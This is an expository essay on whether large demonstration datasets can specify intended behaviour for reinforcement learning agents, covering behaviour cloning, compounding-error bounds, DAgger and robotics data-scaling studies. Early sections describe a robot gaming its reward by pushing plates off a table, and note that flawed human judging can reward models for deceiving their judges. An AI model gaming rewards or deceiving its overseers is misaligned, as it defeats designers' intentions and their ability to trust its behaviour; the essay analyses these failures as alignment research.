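# Whether large demonstration datasets can specify intended behaviour for deep reinforcement learning agents

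## What it means to specify behaviour by demonstration

Specifying behaviour by demonstration means getting a machine to do a task by showing it how. People record or write examples of the right action in many situations, and a learning algorithm adjusts a neural network until its outputs resemble the examples. Engineers use the method for robot arms, self-driving cars, game-playing programs and language models. Researchers call the field imitation learning, or learning from demonstration.

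Training a machine on recorded demonstrations often gets it to do the task, but it is harder to say whether the demonstrations can specify its intended behaviour. Intended behaviour is what the designers would want the machine to do in every situation it may meet, so a specification must also cover situations they did not think of when they made the recordings.

### A robot that clears a table

Suppose a robot has to clear the table after a meal. At each step, its camera and joint sensors supply an observation, and its software picks an action, such as a small movement of the arm or a change of grip. The robot and its software together are an agent, and the rule that picks the action is the agent's policy. In deep learning, the policy is a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. It takes in an observation s and outputs a probability π_θ(a | s) for each available action a. One complete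 run, from the uncleared table to the bare one, is a trajectory, and the number of steps in it is the horizon.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The designers write a reward function, a rule that scores each combination of situation and action, and the algorithm changes the parameters so that the total score over a run goes up. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, write the quantity to maximise as an expected sum over the steps of a trajectory:

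E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over the trajectories that the policy produces. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a plate that reaches the sink at step 100 is worth about 0.37 times as much as one that gets there at step 0.

Suppose the designers of a table-clearing robot give it one point for every plate that its camera no longer detects on the table. Carrying a plate to the sink earns the point, but pushing it off the edge earns the same point sooner, and the discount factor makes earlier points worth more. If the designers add a penalty for broken crockery, the robot may stack the plates on a chair instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an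 egg as examples of tasks for which a suitable reward is hard to construct. The paper explains that the reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and that a simple function that roughly captures the task will often lead to behaviour that scores well without satisfying the designers.

Demonstrating the task seems to avoid this problem. A person steers the arm through the whole job a few thousand times, including the sink, and nobody has to write a formula for "cleared properly". Gammelli and colleagues add the practical point that trial and error can be costly or unsafe when a robot works close to people, and that an expert's recordings let the designers avoid some or all of it.

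People cannot easily demonstrate some tasks. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of controlling a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's. They instead had people compare pairs of short video clips and trained a reward function on the answers. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, they got a simulated robot to do backflips. A demonstration provides more information per example, because it supplies the action itself while a comparison shows only which of two attempts is better, but somebody has to be able to produce it.

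### Behaviour cloning and its loss

The plainest way to use demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which is supervised training of a policy to predict the demonstrated actions. The designers collect a dataset of N pairs, each consisting of an observation sᵢ and the action aᵢ that the demonstrator took. They choose a network. Then they adjust θ to make this loss as small as possible:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

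This loss is the average negative log-probability that the policy gives to the demonstrated actions. An example adds about 0.11 to the sum (using natural logarithms) if the policy gives the demonstrated action a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if the probability is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. Other losses include the squared error between the predicted and demonstrated movements, and Gammelli and colleagues also give a weighted version in which better actions count for more.

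When demonstrators disagree, the policy that minimises the loss reproduces the frequencies of their choices. Suppose people lift a certain cup by the handle 70% of the time and by the rim 30% of the time. The lowest average loss for that cup is about 0.61, which the policy reaches by giving the two grips probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The policy also reproduces mistakes. If people fumble a wine glass in one recording out of fifty, and nothing in the observation distinguishes those occasions, the best-fitting policy fumbles it one time in fifty as well.

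The sum also runs only over the observations in the dataset, so L(θ) stays the same if the policy's actions change only on other observations.

### What a dataset might fix

A demonstration dataset could specify any one of three things without specifying the others: what the agent does in the recorded situations, what it does in situations nobody recorded, and the goal the demonstrator had in mind.

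Suppose a robot is trained to clear tables from recordings in which the diners have always left the room. One trained network might clear any plate in view, while another clears plates only when nobody is sitting at the table. Both give the same probabilities on every recorded observation, so their losses are equal. But if a guest puts down her fork halfway through dinner, only the first network will take her plate. Another million recordings of empty dining rooms would not have separated the two policies. This is usually called underdetermination, meaning that several policies fit the same data equally well but behave differently outside it.

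The same behaviour can serve different goals. The more considerate robot might leave the plate because people like to finish their food, or because an arm should keep away from people. These goals call for different actions when the guest holds out an empty plate and asks the robot to take it. Designers who knew the goal could in principle work out the right action for cases they had never recorded. This is the attraction of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from the demonstrator's actions. But behaviour cloning does not try to recover a goal, and a policy could act well across a wide range of dinners without containing one.

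So the claim that a large enough set of demonstrations specifies intended behaviour breaks up into four premises:

- The examples are right, meaning that each recorded action is the one the designers would want in that situation.
- The examples cover the situations that matter.
- Fitting the examples settles what the agent does in the situations they leave out.
- Later training leaves the result in place.

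Wide coverage can partly make up for poor generalisation. If the recordings covered every situation that mattered, the fitted network's behaviour in other situations would be unimportant, but no dataset comes close to that. Ten objects that can each be in any of twenty places allow about ten trillion arrangements of the table, while a million recordings of a hundred steps each hold a hundred million observations. The network does not need to be trained on all of these arrangements, since most call for much the same movements, but it must then generalise from the recorded arrangements to the rest.

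Machine learning theory normally justifies generalising from training data by assuming that training and test data come from the same distribution. *Dive into Deep Learning*'s chapter *Generalization* explains that without this assumption, any conclusion about the test data needs strong assumptions about how the two distributions relate. The assumption is doubtful for an agent from the start, because its own actions help determine what it observes next. Small errors can lead it into situations that the demonstrator never entered, where it makes larger errors.

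A good fit to the training set does not help much in choosing between policies either. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning*, classification models can usually fit every training example perfectly, even in sets of millions, and practitioners often choose among architectures that all reach zero training error. The same applies to behaviour cloning over a fixed list of actions, which is a classification problem. Deep networks do often generalise well in practice, but this depends on the architecture, the optimiser and any earlier training as well as the demonstrations.

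Developers often follow behaviour cloning with reinforcement learning, which changes the same parameters that the demonstrations set in order to increase reward. If the agent gets more reward for putting plates on the floor, a few thousand careful recordings provide only the starting point for that training.

### Alignment as a problem of data quality

An aligned agent, in the loose sense used here, does what its designers intend. In *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?*, Jacob Hilton (2022) proposed treating a large part of the alignment problem as a matter of data quality. He was writing about outer alignment, the first half of a two-step plan. An interviewee of Daniel Filan's, quoted in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, describes the plan roughly as developing an objective that captures what humans want, then building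 a system that has internalised it. Hilton wrote that outer alignment is solved if the training data correctly favour aligned behaviour over unaligned behaviour.

He defined outer alignment for the case he mainly had in mind, human feedback that serves as a reward. It holds when some aligned policy gets a higher average reward on the training distribution than any unaligned policy. For behaviour cloning, the counterpart would be an aligned policy with a lower average loss than any unaligned one.

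Alignment researchers mostly worry about errors that arise because a task is too hard for people to judge. Such errors reward a model for deceiving its judges, and they get worse as models become more capable. Hilton took those worries seriously but thought ordinary carelessness could be just as bad, since even a perfect method would be useless if the people supplying the data didn't follow it. The safeguards depend on the amount of data. Researchers can scrutinise every example in a small dataset, and perhaps even open it to public discussion, but they have to delegate the work on a large one. Delegation requires training materials and quality control, and it creates the risk that somebody inserts bad examples on purpose. One commenter gave the example of Google's search ratings, for which thousands of professional raters use a 200-page handbook that explains what a good search result is.

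Collecting more demonstrations is the obvious way to improve coverage, but it also makes it hard to ensure that each one is correct, so it is difficult to rely on size alone. Hilton thought that developers might in practice collect a larger amount of lower-quality data and a smaller amount of higher-quality data. He called such a mix a quality-quantity curve, and developers would have to decide which curve to follow.

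Hilton was unsure how much data would be needed. Larger pretrained models learn from fewer examples, and once a model understands what people mean, telling it to act on their intentions adds very little information. On that view, a handful of examples would point to something the model had already learned, and the premise about generalisation would depend largely on pretraining. But Hilton also noted that training schemes that rely on the model's own reasoning may be unstable, and that harder, more specialised tasks may need more instruction about how to behave. In the comments, one reader thought that under a few hundred hours of human feedback was a good target. Hilton replied that recent systems had used thousands of hours, and that developers could probably afford far more if alignment required it.

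The same reader objected to the whole framing. He or she conceded that one could collect perfectly labelled data on human actions and train a large network until it converged, and that the result would be "as aligned as a human on-distribution", that is, in the kinds of situation sampled. But the reader did not count that as a real solution, which would have to work with data of a quantity and quality that people can obtain. It would also have to handle new situations from the start, because nobody can build a system that generalises poorly and add the missing ability later. Another commenter wrote that for any training loss a network can achieve, many policies achieve it, some good and some bad.

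Hilton agreed that data quality does not guarantee robustness, meaning good behaviour away from the training distribution, but he considered this a separate question. He had some sympathy with the objection as an argument against splitting alignment into outer alignment and robustness at all, but he did not think it showed that data quality is a poor way to think about outer alignment. He also pointed out that several serious proposals for outer alignment rely on generic training objectives, such as reinforcement learning, and that none of them would work without good enough data.

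Hilton's answer seems a fair defence of his own thesis, though it depends on how one reads the definition. In the example of the two table-clearing robots, the policy that takes the guest's dinner has exactly the same loss as the one that waits. If "unaligned" covers misbehaviour anywhere, the recordings do not favour the aligned policy. No dataset with gaps could, since a bad policy can copy the good one on the examples and misbehave in the gaps. If "unaligned" covers only misbehaviour on the training distribution, good data can meet the definition, and the guest's plate becomes a problem of robustness. Hilton's reply suggests that he meant this narrower reading. Someone who claims that demonstrations specify intended behaviour cannot adopt it, because a specification has to settle what the robot should do when a guest has not finished eating.

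## How many demonstrations an agent needs to match the demonstrator

In 1988 Dean Pomerleau described ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van after training on recordings of human driving. Human drivers rarely stray far from the middle of their lane, so the recordings contained almost no examples of steering back from the edge of the road. Pomerleau noticed that if the network drifted to the edge, it would not have been shown what to do there.

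Some drift is almost certain, because no network copies its training data perfectly. If the network steers a little too far left, the next camera image shows the road from slightly left of where the driver usually was. The network has seen few images like that, so its next mistake is likely to be bigger, and the image after that will be even less like the training data. This is called compounding error, and it can take a van off the road even if the network predicts the driver's steering almost perfectly on the recorded images.

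To work out how many demonstrations would prevent this, learning theorists compare the rewards that the agent and the demonstrator collect. They write J(π) for the average total reward that a policy π collects over a run of H steps, π* for the demonstrator's policy and π̂ for the learned one. The reward gap J(π*) − J(π̂) is how much worse the agent does than the demonstrator. The agent never observes this reward, which stands for whatever the designers care about. The demonstrator does not have to be especially good at collecting it.

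### The quadratic bound

Suppose that on the demonstrator's own runs, the learned policy would choose a different action on a fraction ε of the steps. The probability that it departs from the demonstrator at least once in a run is then at most H·ε. In the worst case, a single departure forfeits everything the run could have earned. If R is the range of the total reward, from the worst run to the best, this gives:

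J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ R · H · ε

When every step is worth up to one point, R equals H and the gap can grow with the square of the horizon. Over 100 steps, a policy that errs on one step in a thousand could lose 10 points out of 100. If the steps were unconnected, like 100 separate photographs to label, a policy with the same error rate would lose a tenth of a point.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) traces this bound to a 2010 paper by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, who showed that it cannot be improved in general, even for an environment with only three states. The ditch example gives an idea of why, since a van that makes one bad turn near the start and cannot get out of the ditch loses every remaining point.

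The error rate ε depends on the amount of data. Let n be the number of demonstrated trajectories and Π the policy class, the set of all policies the network can represent. The analysis treats Π as finite to keep the algebra simple, and |Π| is the number of policies in it. In standard theory, the best-fitting policy has an error rate of order ln|Π|/n. Combining the two parts gives a gap of order R·H·ln|Π|/n. For many years this was the usual estimate of how far behaviour cloning falls short of the demonstrator.

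### DAgger

Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, proposed a way round the problem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). Their algorithm, DAgger, is short for dataset aggregation. It gets the missing examples by letting the learner make its mistakes and asking the demonstrator what to do about them. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) sets out the loop in formulas, which amount to these steps:

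1. Train a first policy on the demonstrator's recordings.
2. Run a mixture of the two policies, π_t = β_t·π* + (1 − β_t)·π̂_t. The weight β_t sets how often the demonstrator takes over in round t.
3. Have the demonstrator label every situation the run reached with the action he or she would have taken there.
4. Add the labelled situations to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole set, and go back to step 2.

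With ALVINN, the policy would drift towards the left edge, the driver would label those images "steer right", and the next policy would have examples of recovery to learn from.

Step 4 chooses the policy that does best on all the data so far, which is a known strategy in online learning. A method in that field has "no regret" if its average loss approaches that of the best single choice in hindsight. As the demonstrator takes over less often in DAgger, each round's loss comes increasingly from situations that the current policy reached. A low average loss therefore means that at least one policy in the sequence performs well in the situations it reaches, which plain behaviour cloning does not ensure.

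Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger on two video games. The labels came from a human expert's steering in Super Tux Kart, a 3D racing game, and from a near-optimal planning program in Super Mario Bros. DAgger did better than the earlier methods on both.

How much DAgger helps depends on whether mistakes can be corrected. Foster and colleagues measure this with a recoverability parameter μ, the most reward an agent can lose from one wrong action if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. DAgger's reward gap is of order μ·H·ln|Π|/n. In an empty car park, μ is small because the driver can steer back. On a cliff road, μ may be as large as R, which makes the bound no better than the quadratic one.

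Labelling the situations that an unreliable policy reaches requires someone to be available throughout training. Foster and colleagues point out that this is costly or infeasible in many applications, which is one reason most practitioners still train on fixed recordings.

### Counting whole runs instead of steps

Foster and colleagues asked whether the extra factor of H comes from the fixed recordings themselves or only from how people had analysed them. In the simplest case it comes from the analysis, and a short argument shows why.

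Take a deterministic demonstrator, who always does the same thing in the same situation, and count a policy as wrong on a run if it disagrees with the demonstrator at any step. Suppose some policy is wrong on a fraction p of runs. The probability that it still agrees with all n demonstrations is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). There are |Π| candidates, so the probability that any policy this bad slips through is at most |Π|·e^(−pn). Setting this equal to a small failure probability δ gives p = ln(|Π|/δ)/n. On runs where the learned policy never disagrees, it collects exactly what the demonstrator would have collected. On the others it loses at most R. So, with probability at least 1 − δ:

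J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ R · ln(|Π|/δ) / n

The horizon, H, appears only through R. The older analysis bounded the error per step, then multiplied by H to bound the chance of a mistake anywhere in a run. Both parts are correct, but their worst cases don't occur together. The error per step can be as high as ln|Π|/n only if a policy's mistakes are concentrated in a few runs, whereas the factor of H is needed only if each mistake falls in a different run.

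This version covers policies that never randomise and that fit every recording exactly. The main theorem of Foster and colleagues is about log loss, the usual loss L(θ) of behaviour cloning. They compare the learner's runs with the demonstrator's by the squared Hellinger distance, a sum over all possible runs:

D² = Σ (√P(run) − √Q(run))²

Here P and Q are the probabilities of a run under the two policies. D² is 0 if the policies produce the same runs equally often, and 2 if they have no run in common. Minimising log loss amounts to maximum-likelihood estimation of the demonstrator's distribution over runs, and standard results for that method give D² ≤ 2·ln(|Π|/δ)/n. Foster and colleagues then prove that for a deterministic demonstrator the reward gap is at most 4R·D². Their final bound is:

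J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

This result holds if the demonstrator is deterministic, the policy class contains the demonstrator's policy so that a perfect copy is possible, and the agent uses the same policy at every time step, as nearly all practical systems do. If the agent learned a separate policy for each step, ln|Π| would grow in proportion to H, and with one point per step the quadratic growth would return.

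Training uses no reward function, and D² depends only on situations and actions, so a single learned policy meets the bound for every reward with range R, including one that the designers could never have written down. This is about as close as learning theory comes to supporting the idea that demonstrations can replace a written objective. But R still depends on what the designers care about, and catastrophic outcomes would make it very large. The bound also compares the agent with the demonstrator only on runs that start the same way as the recordings and take place in the same environment, so if every recorded table was in an empty dining room, the guarantee covers only empty dining rooms.

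### A worked example

Suppose a run lasts 100 steps and each step is worth up to one point, so R and H are both 100. Suppose also that ln|Π| is 700 and the designers will accept a gap of one point, or 1% of the maximum. If we ignore constants and the failure probability, the new bound on the gap is 100 × 700 / n, which equals one point when n is about 70,000 trajectories. The old bound has another factor of 100 and gives about 7 million.

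If the number of steps doubles and the target stays at 1%, the new figure remains 70,000 because R and the permitted gap both double, while the old figure rises to 14 million. In the original example, the figure for DAgger with μ = 1, meaning that a single mistake never loses the agent more than one point, is also 70,000. By this measure, having the demonstrator available improves on fixed recordings only if every mistake loses less than one point.

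The ratio between these numbers is more reliable than the numbers themselves. Restoring the constant of 8 and allowing a 5% failure probability raises the 70,000 to about 563,000. A value of 700 for ln|Π| corresponds to about 1,000 bits, or some thirty 32-bit parameters. A network with a million of these parameters would have an ln|Π| of about 22 million, for which the same formula would require over two billion trajectories. Networks learn useful behaviour from far fewer, so counting every possible parameter setting must greatly overstate the number of policies that training effectively selects from. The theory extends to finer measures of size, but they can't be determined just by inspecting a large network.

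### What interaction can still add

Foster and colleagues also prove a lower bound by constructing a problem with two situations, two actions and two candidate policies, in which no algorithm can guarantee a gap smaller than a constant times H/n. This holds even if the demonstrator labels the learner's own runs and mistakes are easy to correct. So no interactive method can beat log-loss cloning on every problem that meets the three conditions.

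An interactive method can still do better than learning from recordings on particular problems. In one construction, a run has just two steps. The demonstrator's first action follows a very complicated random pattern, but a bad first action is easy to correct in the second step. A learner with only recordings must learn the pattern, which takes more data as the pattern gets more complex. DAgger can ignore the first step and learn the correction from a few runs. In another construction, the environment contains a situation that would reveal which of two policies the demonstrator is following, but the demonstrator never goes there. Neither the recordings nor DAgger's runs include that situation, so only a learner that deliberately explores will find it.

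Foster and colleagues call these examples somewhat contrived, but they expect that the benefits of interactive training widely reported in robotics are real. They also expect that the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain those benefits.

### The experiments

To test the prediction about horizons, Foster and colleagues trained policies on runs of 50 to 500 steps. The tasks included Walker2d, in which a simulated two-legged figure has to walk to the right, and BeamRider, an Atari game in which the player shoots down enemies. The demonstrators were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, with their randomness switched off. Each imitator started from random parameters but had the same architecture as its demonstrator, which guaranteed that some setting of its parameters would copy the demonstrator perfectly. The researchers rescaled the rewards so that the demonstrator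 averaged one point per run at every horizon.

The reward gap hardly changed with run length in Walker2d, but it shrank slightly on longer runs in BeamRider, perhaps because a longer run contains more examples.

In two other tasks, the gap did grow with the horizon. In one, a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, had to close a string of brackets in the right order, and the gap grew with the length of the string. In the other, a car had to avoid obstacles on a grid, and the gap grew only a little. Foster and colleagues explain both results by the difficulty of the task. Longer bracket strings need a more complicated policy, so ln|Π| rises with H even though the formula has no separate factor for H. As support, they show that the demonstrator networks' weights grew with the horizon, much more for the brackets than for the car. That is reasonable evidence, though the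 size of the weights is only a rough proxy for the complexity of a policy.

These experiments test the theorem in a setting where its assumptions hold. But a human demonstrator is not a neural network with the same architecture as the learner, and people don't always act the same way in the same situation.

### Demonstrators who vary

For a demonstrator who acts partly at random, Foster and colleagues prove a weaker bound. Leaving out constants and logarithms of n and R, the gap is of order:

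√(σ² · ln|Π| / n) + R · ln|Π| / n

σ² measures how much the demonstrator's random choices affect the reward. It is the sum, over all steps, of the squared difference between the reward expected before each choice and the reward expected after it. Varied choices increase σ² only if they lead to different expected rewards. If a person lifts cups sometimes by the handle and sometimes by the rim, the variation adds nothing to σ² when both grips work equally well, but it increases σ² when the rim grip often leads to a dropped cup.

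Because of the square root, halving the gap here can take four times as many trajectories, compared with twice as many for a deterministic demonstrator. In the worst case, σ is as large as R, and the worked example needs about 7 million trajectories for its 1% target. This matches the number under the old bound only because the target and the horizon both happen to contribute a factor of 100. If σ is a tenth of R, the first term requires only about 70,000. Foster and colleagues show that the dependence on σ² is unavoidable, even for interactive methods. Using consistent demonstrators can therefore help far more than adding demonstrators, provided that the inconsistency is of a kind that affects the outcome.

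### Continuous actions

The argument about whole runs depends on the learner getting some runs exactly right. That is plausible when the actions are chess moves or words, but steering angles are continuous. If the driver turned the wheel by 3.20 degrees and the network turns it by 3.21, that counts as an error. By that standard the network will be wrong on practically every run, however many recordings it trains on, and the bound becomes useless.

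*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple example in which a learner sees n exact values of an unknown function whose slope is never steeper than 1. The learner can reduce its average error to about 1/n, but the probability that it predicts a new value exactly is zero. Dividing the steering range into small intervals would make exact agreement possible again, though the rounding errors could compound.

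They also prove that compounding can be far worse than quadratic. They consider a control system in which the next state depends on the current state and action through a rule that the learner doesn't know. The demonstrator is deterministic and smooth, meaning that it takes similar actions in similar states. The system is also strongly stable, meaning that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both without control and under the demonstrator's control. The theorem covers learners that produce what the paper calls simple policies, which are smooth, depend only on the current state, and add the same randomness, if any, in every state.

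For some systems of this kind, the learner can get its error on the demonstrator's own states down to order n^(−s/k), where s describes how smooth the function to be learned is and k how many variables it depends on. Once the learner acts for itself, the error is at least of order:

1.05^H · n^(−s/k)

This holds up to a ceiling set by the smoothness of the policy. When H is 100 steps, 1.05^H is about 130. To cancel that factor with data alone, the learner would need about 130 times as many trajectories if s and k are equal, and about 17,000 times as many if k is twice s. The result applies to any method that works from recordings without further interaction, including inverse reinforcement learning and methods that know the reward.

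The proof uses two systems that respond identically along a line. The demonstrations stay on that line, so the learner cannot tell which system it has. Off the line, the two systems need different corrections. Any smooth policy that copies the demonstrator along the line will amplify small deviations by a constant factor at every step in at least one of the systems. A policy that does nothing would be safe in both, but it would not copy the demonstrator.

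The paper has a one-dimensional version that also shows how to escape. Let x be the deviation from the demonstrator's path and u the correction:

x_next = ±a · x + u

The number a is greater than 1, and the learner doesn't know whether the sign is plus or minus. Near zero, a smooth policy is roughly u = k·x for some fixed k, so the deviation is multiplied at each step by either k + a or k − a. One of these is always at least as large as a, and the deviation grows exponentially. But several richer policies do better:

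- A policy with memory can watch what happens to the deviation over one step, work out the sign and cancel the deviation from then on.
- A policy that chooses between +a·x and −a·x by the toss of a coin has an even chance at each step of removing the deviation completely. The deviation grows quickly while the coin keeps landing wrong, but long losing streaks are rare.
- A policy that isn't smooth can switch between the two corrections depending on how large the deviation is, so that it soon hits on the right one.

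Robotics engineers already use policies with some of these features. In action chunking, the robot commits to several actions at once and carries them out without using new observations. A diffusion policy produces an action by starting from random noise and refining it in stages, so the spread of its choices can differ from state to state. Engineers usually justify such policies by the variety in human demonstrations, but Simchowitz and colleagues found that they also help when the demonstrator never varies. In simulations of their difficult system, diffusion policies did better than plain behaviour cloning, and chunks of four or eight actions improved them further. During one run of plain cloning, the error on held-out recordings kept falling while performance in the simulator got worse, so a designer who watched only the held-out error would have thought training was going well.

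These are worst cases. Walker2d also has continuous actions, but the simple policies that Foster and colleagues trained there showed no such explosion in error over 500 steps. The theorem proves that systems with this problem exist, but an engineer can't use it to determine whether a particular robot arm is one of them.

If the system is unstable, so that deviations grow unless corrected, richer policies don't help either. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for some such systems the error after H steps grows like 2^H, up to its maximum, for any policy, including one with memory and randomness. After 20 steps the factor is above a million. The recordings show no deviations, so they contain no information about which correction would cancel one. In the one-dimensional example there were only two possible corrections, and a policy could try both. The theorem for unstable systems needs a state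 with more dimensions, about 43 for a run of 100 steps, and there are then probably too many possible corrections to try before the deviation reaches full size. The learner has to get the missing information from outside the recordings, for example by experimenting with the system or from a demonstrator who labels its mistakes, as in DAgger.

Recording the demonstrations differently could also help. Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain behaviour cloning works, with error that grows only in proportion to H, if the demonstrator's states are spread widely enough around the usual path and the demonstrator reliably steers back from them. Small random disturbances during the recording can produce that spread, so ALVINN would have learned better from a driver who wobbled and steered back than from one who held the middle of the lane.

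### A demonstrator the network cannot copy

All the favourable results so far assume that some setting of the network's parameters reproduces the demonstrator. This assumption is often false for human demonstrators. A driver may react to a sound that the camera doesn't pick up, or remember a road sign from a minute ago when the network receives only the current image.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses the case where no policy in the class matches the demonstrator exactly. Let ε² be the squared Hellinger distance between the demonstrator and the best policy in the class. The squared distance for the learned policy is at most C·ε² plus a term that shrinks as the number of demonstrations, n, grows. For log loss, C grows in proportion to the episode length, H, even when every policy in the class gives reasonable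 probabilities to every action. If a policy can give probability zero to something the demonstrator does, C may be infinite.

Suppose ε² is 0.0001 and a run lasts 100 steps. The squared distance for the learned policy can then be of order 0.01, which makes the distance of order 0.1. The reward gap scales with the distance, so the learned policy may lose around 10% of the reward range even if the best policy in its class would lose around 1%. More demonstrations don't remove this error, because C·ε² doesn't depend on n.

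Rohatgi and colleagues show that the recordings contain enough information to keep C constant as the horizon grows, using an existing statistical method called the ρ-estimator. It compares each pair of candidate policies by the probability they assign to whole trajectories, and limits how much any one trajectory can affect the result. But this requires solving a nested optimisation over pairs of policies, which is impractical for large networks.

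There is no easy fix within ordinary training either. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for any method built from a separate loss for each step, including some interactive methods, there are cases where C grows with H. They acknowledge that the proof is limited because it uses an ε² of 2^(−H), which is so small that a hundred times as much would still be negligible in practice. The result for log loss, which most developers use, doesn't have this limitation.

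They also show, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can bring C close to a constant for a simplified model of text generation in which the network's features are fixed and training adjusts only their weights. When each step has only two possible actions, more computation can reduce C by any constant factor, but C still grows with the horizon. The other way to reduce the error is to enlarge the policy class so that it comes closer to the demonstrator, for instance by giving the network a memory or a microphone. This lowers ε² but raises ln|Π|, and therefore the number of demonstrations the agent needs.

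## What larger demonstration sets improve and what they leave open

The guarantees in learning theory apply to an agent that works in the same environments as its demonstrator. Most robot makers also want their robots to work in new environments. A robot that learned to clear tables in a hundred homes, for example, should be able to clear them in a home it has never entered. No theorem gives the number of demonstrations this takes, so researchers have had to measure it by training policies on increasingly large datasets and testing them in new places.

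### Success in new places

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with a hand-held gripper that captures a person's movements in a form a robot arm can repeat. In one task, the robot poured water from a bottle into a mug and put the bottle on a coaster. The researchers trained 21 policies on demonstrations from one room, using up to 32 bottles and varying the number of demonstrations, and tested each policy with eight bottles it had not seen. Human testers scored every step. With eight bottles in the training data, the policies could get more than 80% of the points, and with 32, more than 90%. New rooms were harder than new bottles, but scores rose there too.

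The improvement roughly followed a power law, so each doubling of the number of rooms or objects removed a similar fraction of the remaining shortfall. Extra demonstrations in the same room soon stopped helping. About 60 per room worked as well as 120, and a fixed total worked better when spread over more rooms. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend about 50 demonstrations in each of as many rooms as possible, with a different object in each. Four people followed this plan for one afternoon, recording themselves folding towels and unplugging chargers. The resulting policies succeeded about 90% of the time in eight new rooms with new objects.

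Each of those policies does a single task. Xiaomi's robotics team, in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), used over 100,000 hours of hand-held recordings to train one network for many tasks. The network turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. To measure the effect of data, the team pretrained versions of it on up to 20,000 hours, then gave them all the same further training on robot data. It tested them on chores such as storing shoes and packing bags, in places that were not in their training data. A version with no pretraining on movements succeeded 26% of the time. The success rate was 53% with 2,500 hours, 69% with 10,000 and 75% with 20,000. The gains shrank as data grew, from 27 points for the first 2,500 hours to six for the last 10,000.

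Xiaomi's model was less successful at tasks that required new combinations of skills. On a benchmark of simulated kitchens, it succeeded in 80% of attempts on simple tasks, 57% on multi-step tasks with demonstrations, and 32% on multi-step tasks without them. The best earlier system had reached 15% on multi-step tasks without demonstrations.

AgiBot, another robot maker, also found that success depends on what the data contain. In *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), its team trained a model on amounts of data ranging from 300 to 30,000 hours and tested it on 100 real-robot tasks with new scenes, lighting and objects. As the data increased, success rose from 17.1% to 44.1% on one robot, and from 13.4% to 31.1% on another that had supplied less than 2% of the data. The amount of data for a skill correlated strongly with success at it (0.80). The team did not hold computation constant, so the extra data may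 not explain the whole gain.

*A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports a steady rise on three kinds of robot as pretraining data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) fits a formula to such a rise. The data in this case were first-person recordings of people, and with H hours of them the success rate was approximately:

SR = a + b · log₁₀ H

In the setting closest to the robot's own demonstrations, the success rate rose from 71.2% with 100 hours of data to 80.0% with 10,000, or about 4.4 percentage points for every tenfold increase. If that rate continued, reaching 90% would take nearly two million hours, while the robotics company Generalist AI has reported a dataset of more than 270,000 hours. The gains were larger in new scenes, where there was more room for improvement.

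*Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, cites a meta-analysis of 327 papers that also found power-law improvements with more data, larger models and more computation, though controlled studies are still rare, according to the review. How much data a policy needs also depends on the precision the task requires. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) measured how many demonstrations, N, a policy needed to reach a given success rate at different levels of precision in three manipulation tasks. The logarithm of N was roughly linear in 1/(P − c), where P is the permitted error and c is a constant for the task. Under that formula, N grows without limit as P shrinks towards c.

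This is good evidence that larger and more varied datasets improve coverage, and that networks generalise from one kitchen to another. But the success rates count completed tasks, so a policy could score 75% on tidying tables whether or not it would leave a plate in front of someone who was still eating.

### What poorer demonstrations are worth

Recording a large dataset takes many people, some less skilled than others. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares how many demonstrations operators of different skill levels must supply for the same success rate. The study used recordings of two simulated robot tasks, putting a square nut on a rod and moving a can from one bin to another. The operators included two experienced people and two inexperienced ones, and each person recorded 50 demonstrations per task. Guo and colleagues trained hundreds of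 policies on different amounts and mixtures of this data to make the comparison.

On the nut task, with a time limit of 25 seconds, the inexperienced operators had to supply 1.55 times as many demonstrations as the experienced pair, or about 62 to match 40. Most of the difference was due to speed. The inexperienced operators took nearly twice as long, and the policies copied their pace. With a 100-second limit, the ratio fell to 1.11. On the can task it fell only from 1.88 to 1.61, so the poorer demonstrations there had other faults that extra time did not fix.

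Whether a slow success counts as intended behaviour is up to the designers, and nothing in the recordings marks the slower pace as unwanted.

Mixing the groups had a further cost. If demonstrations kept their value in a mixed set, a half-and-half set for the nut task would need 1.22 times as many as an all-experienced one:

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1.55) ≈ 1.22

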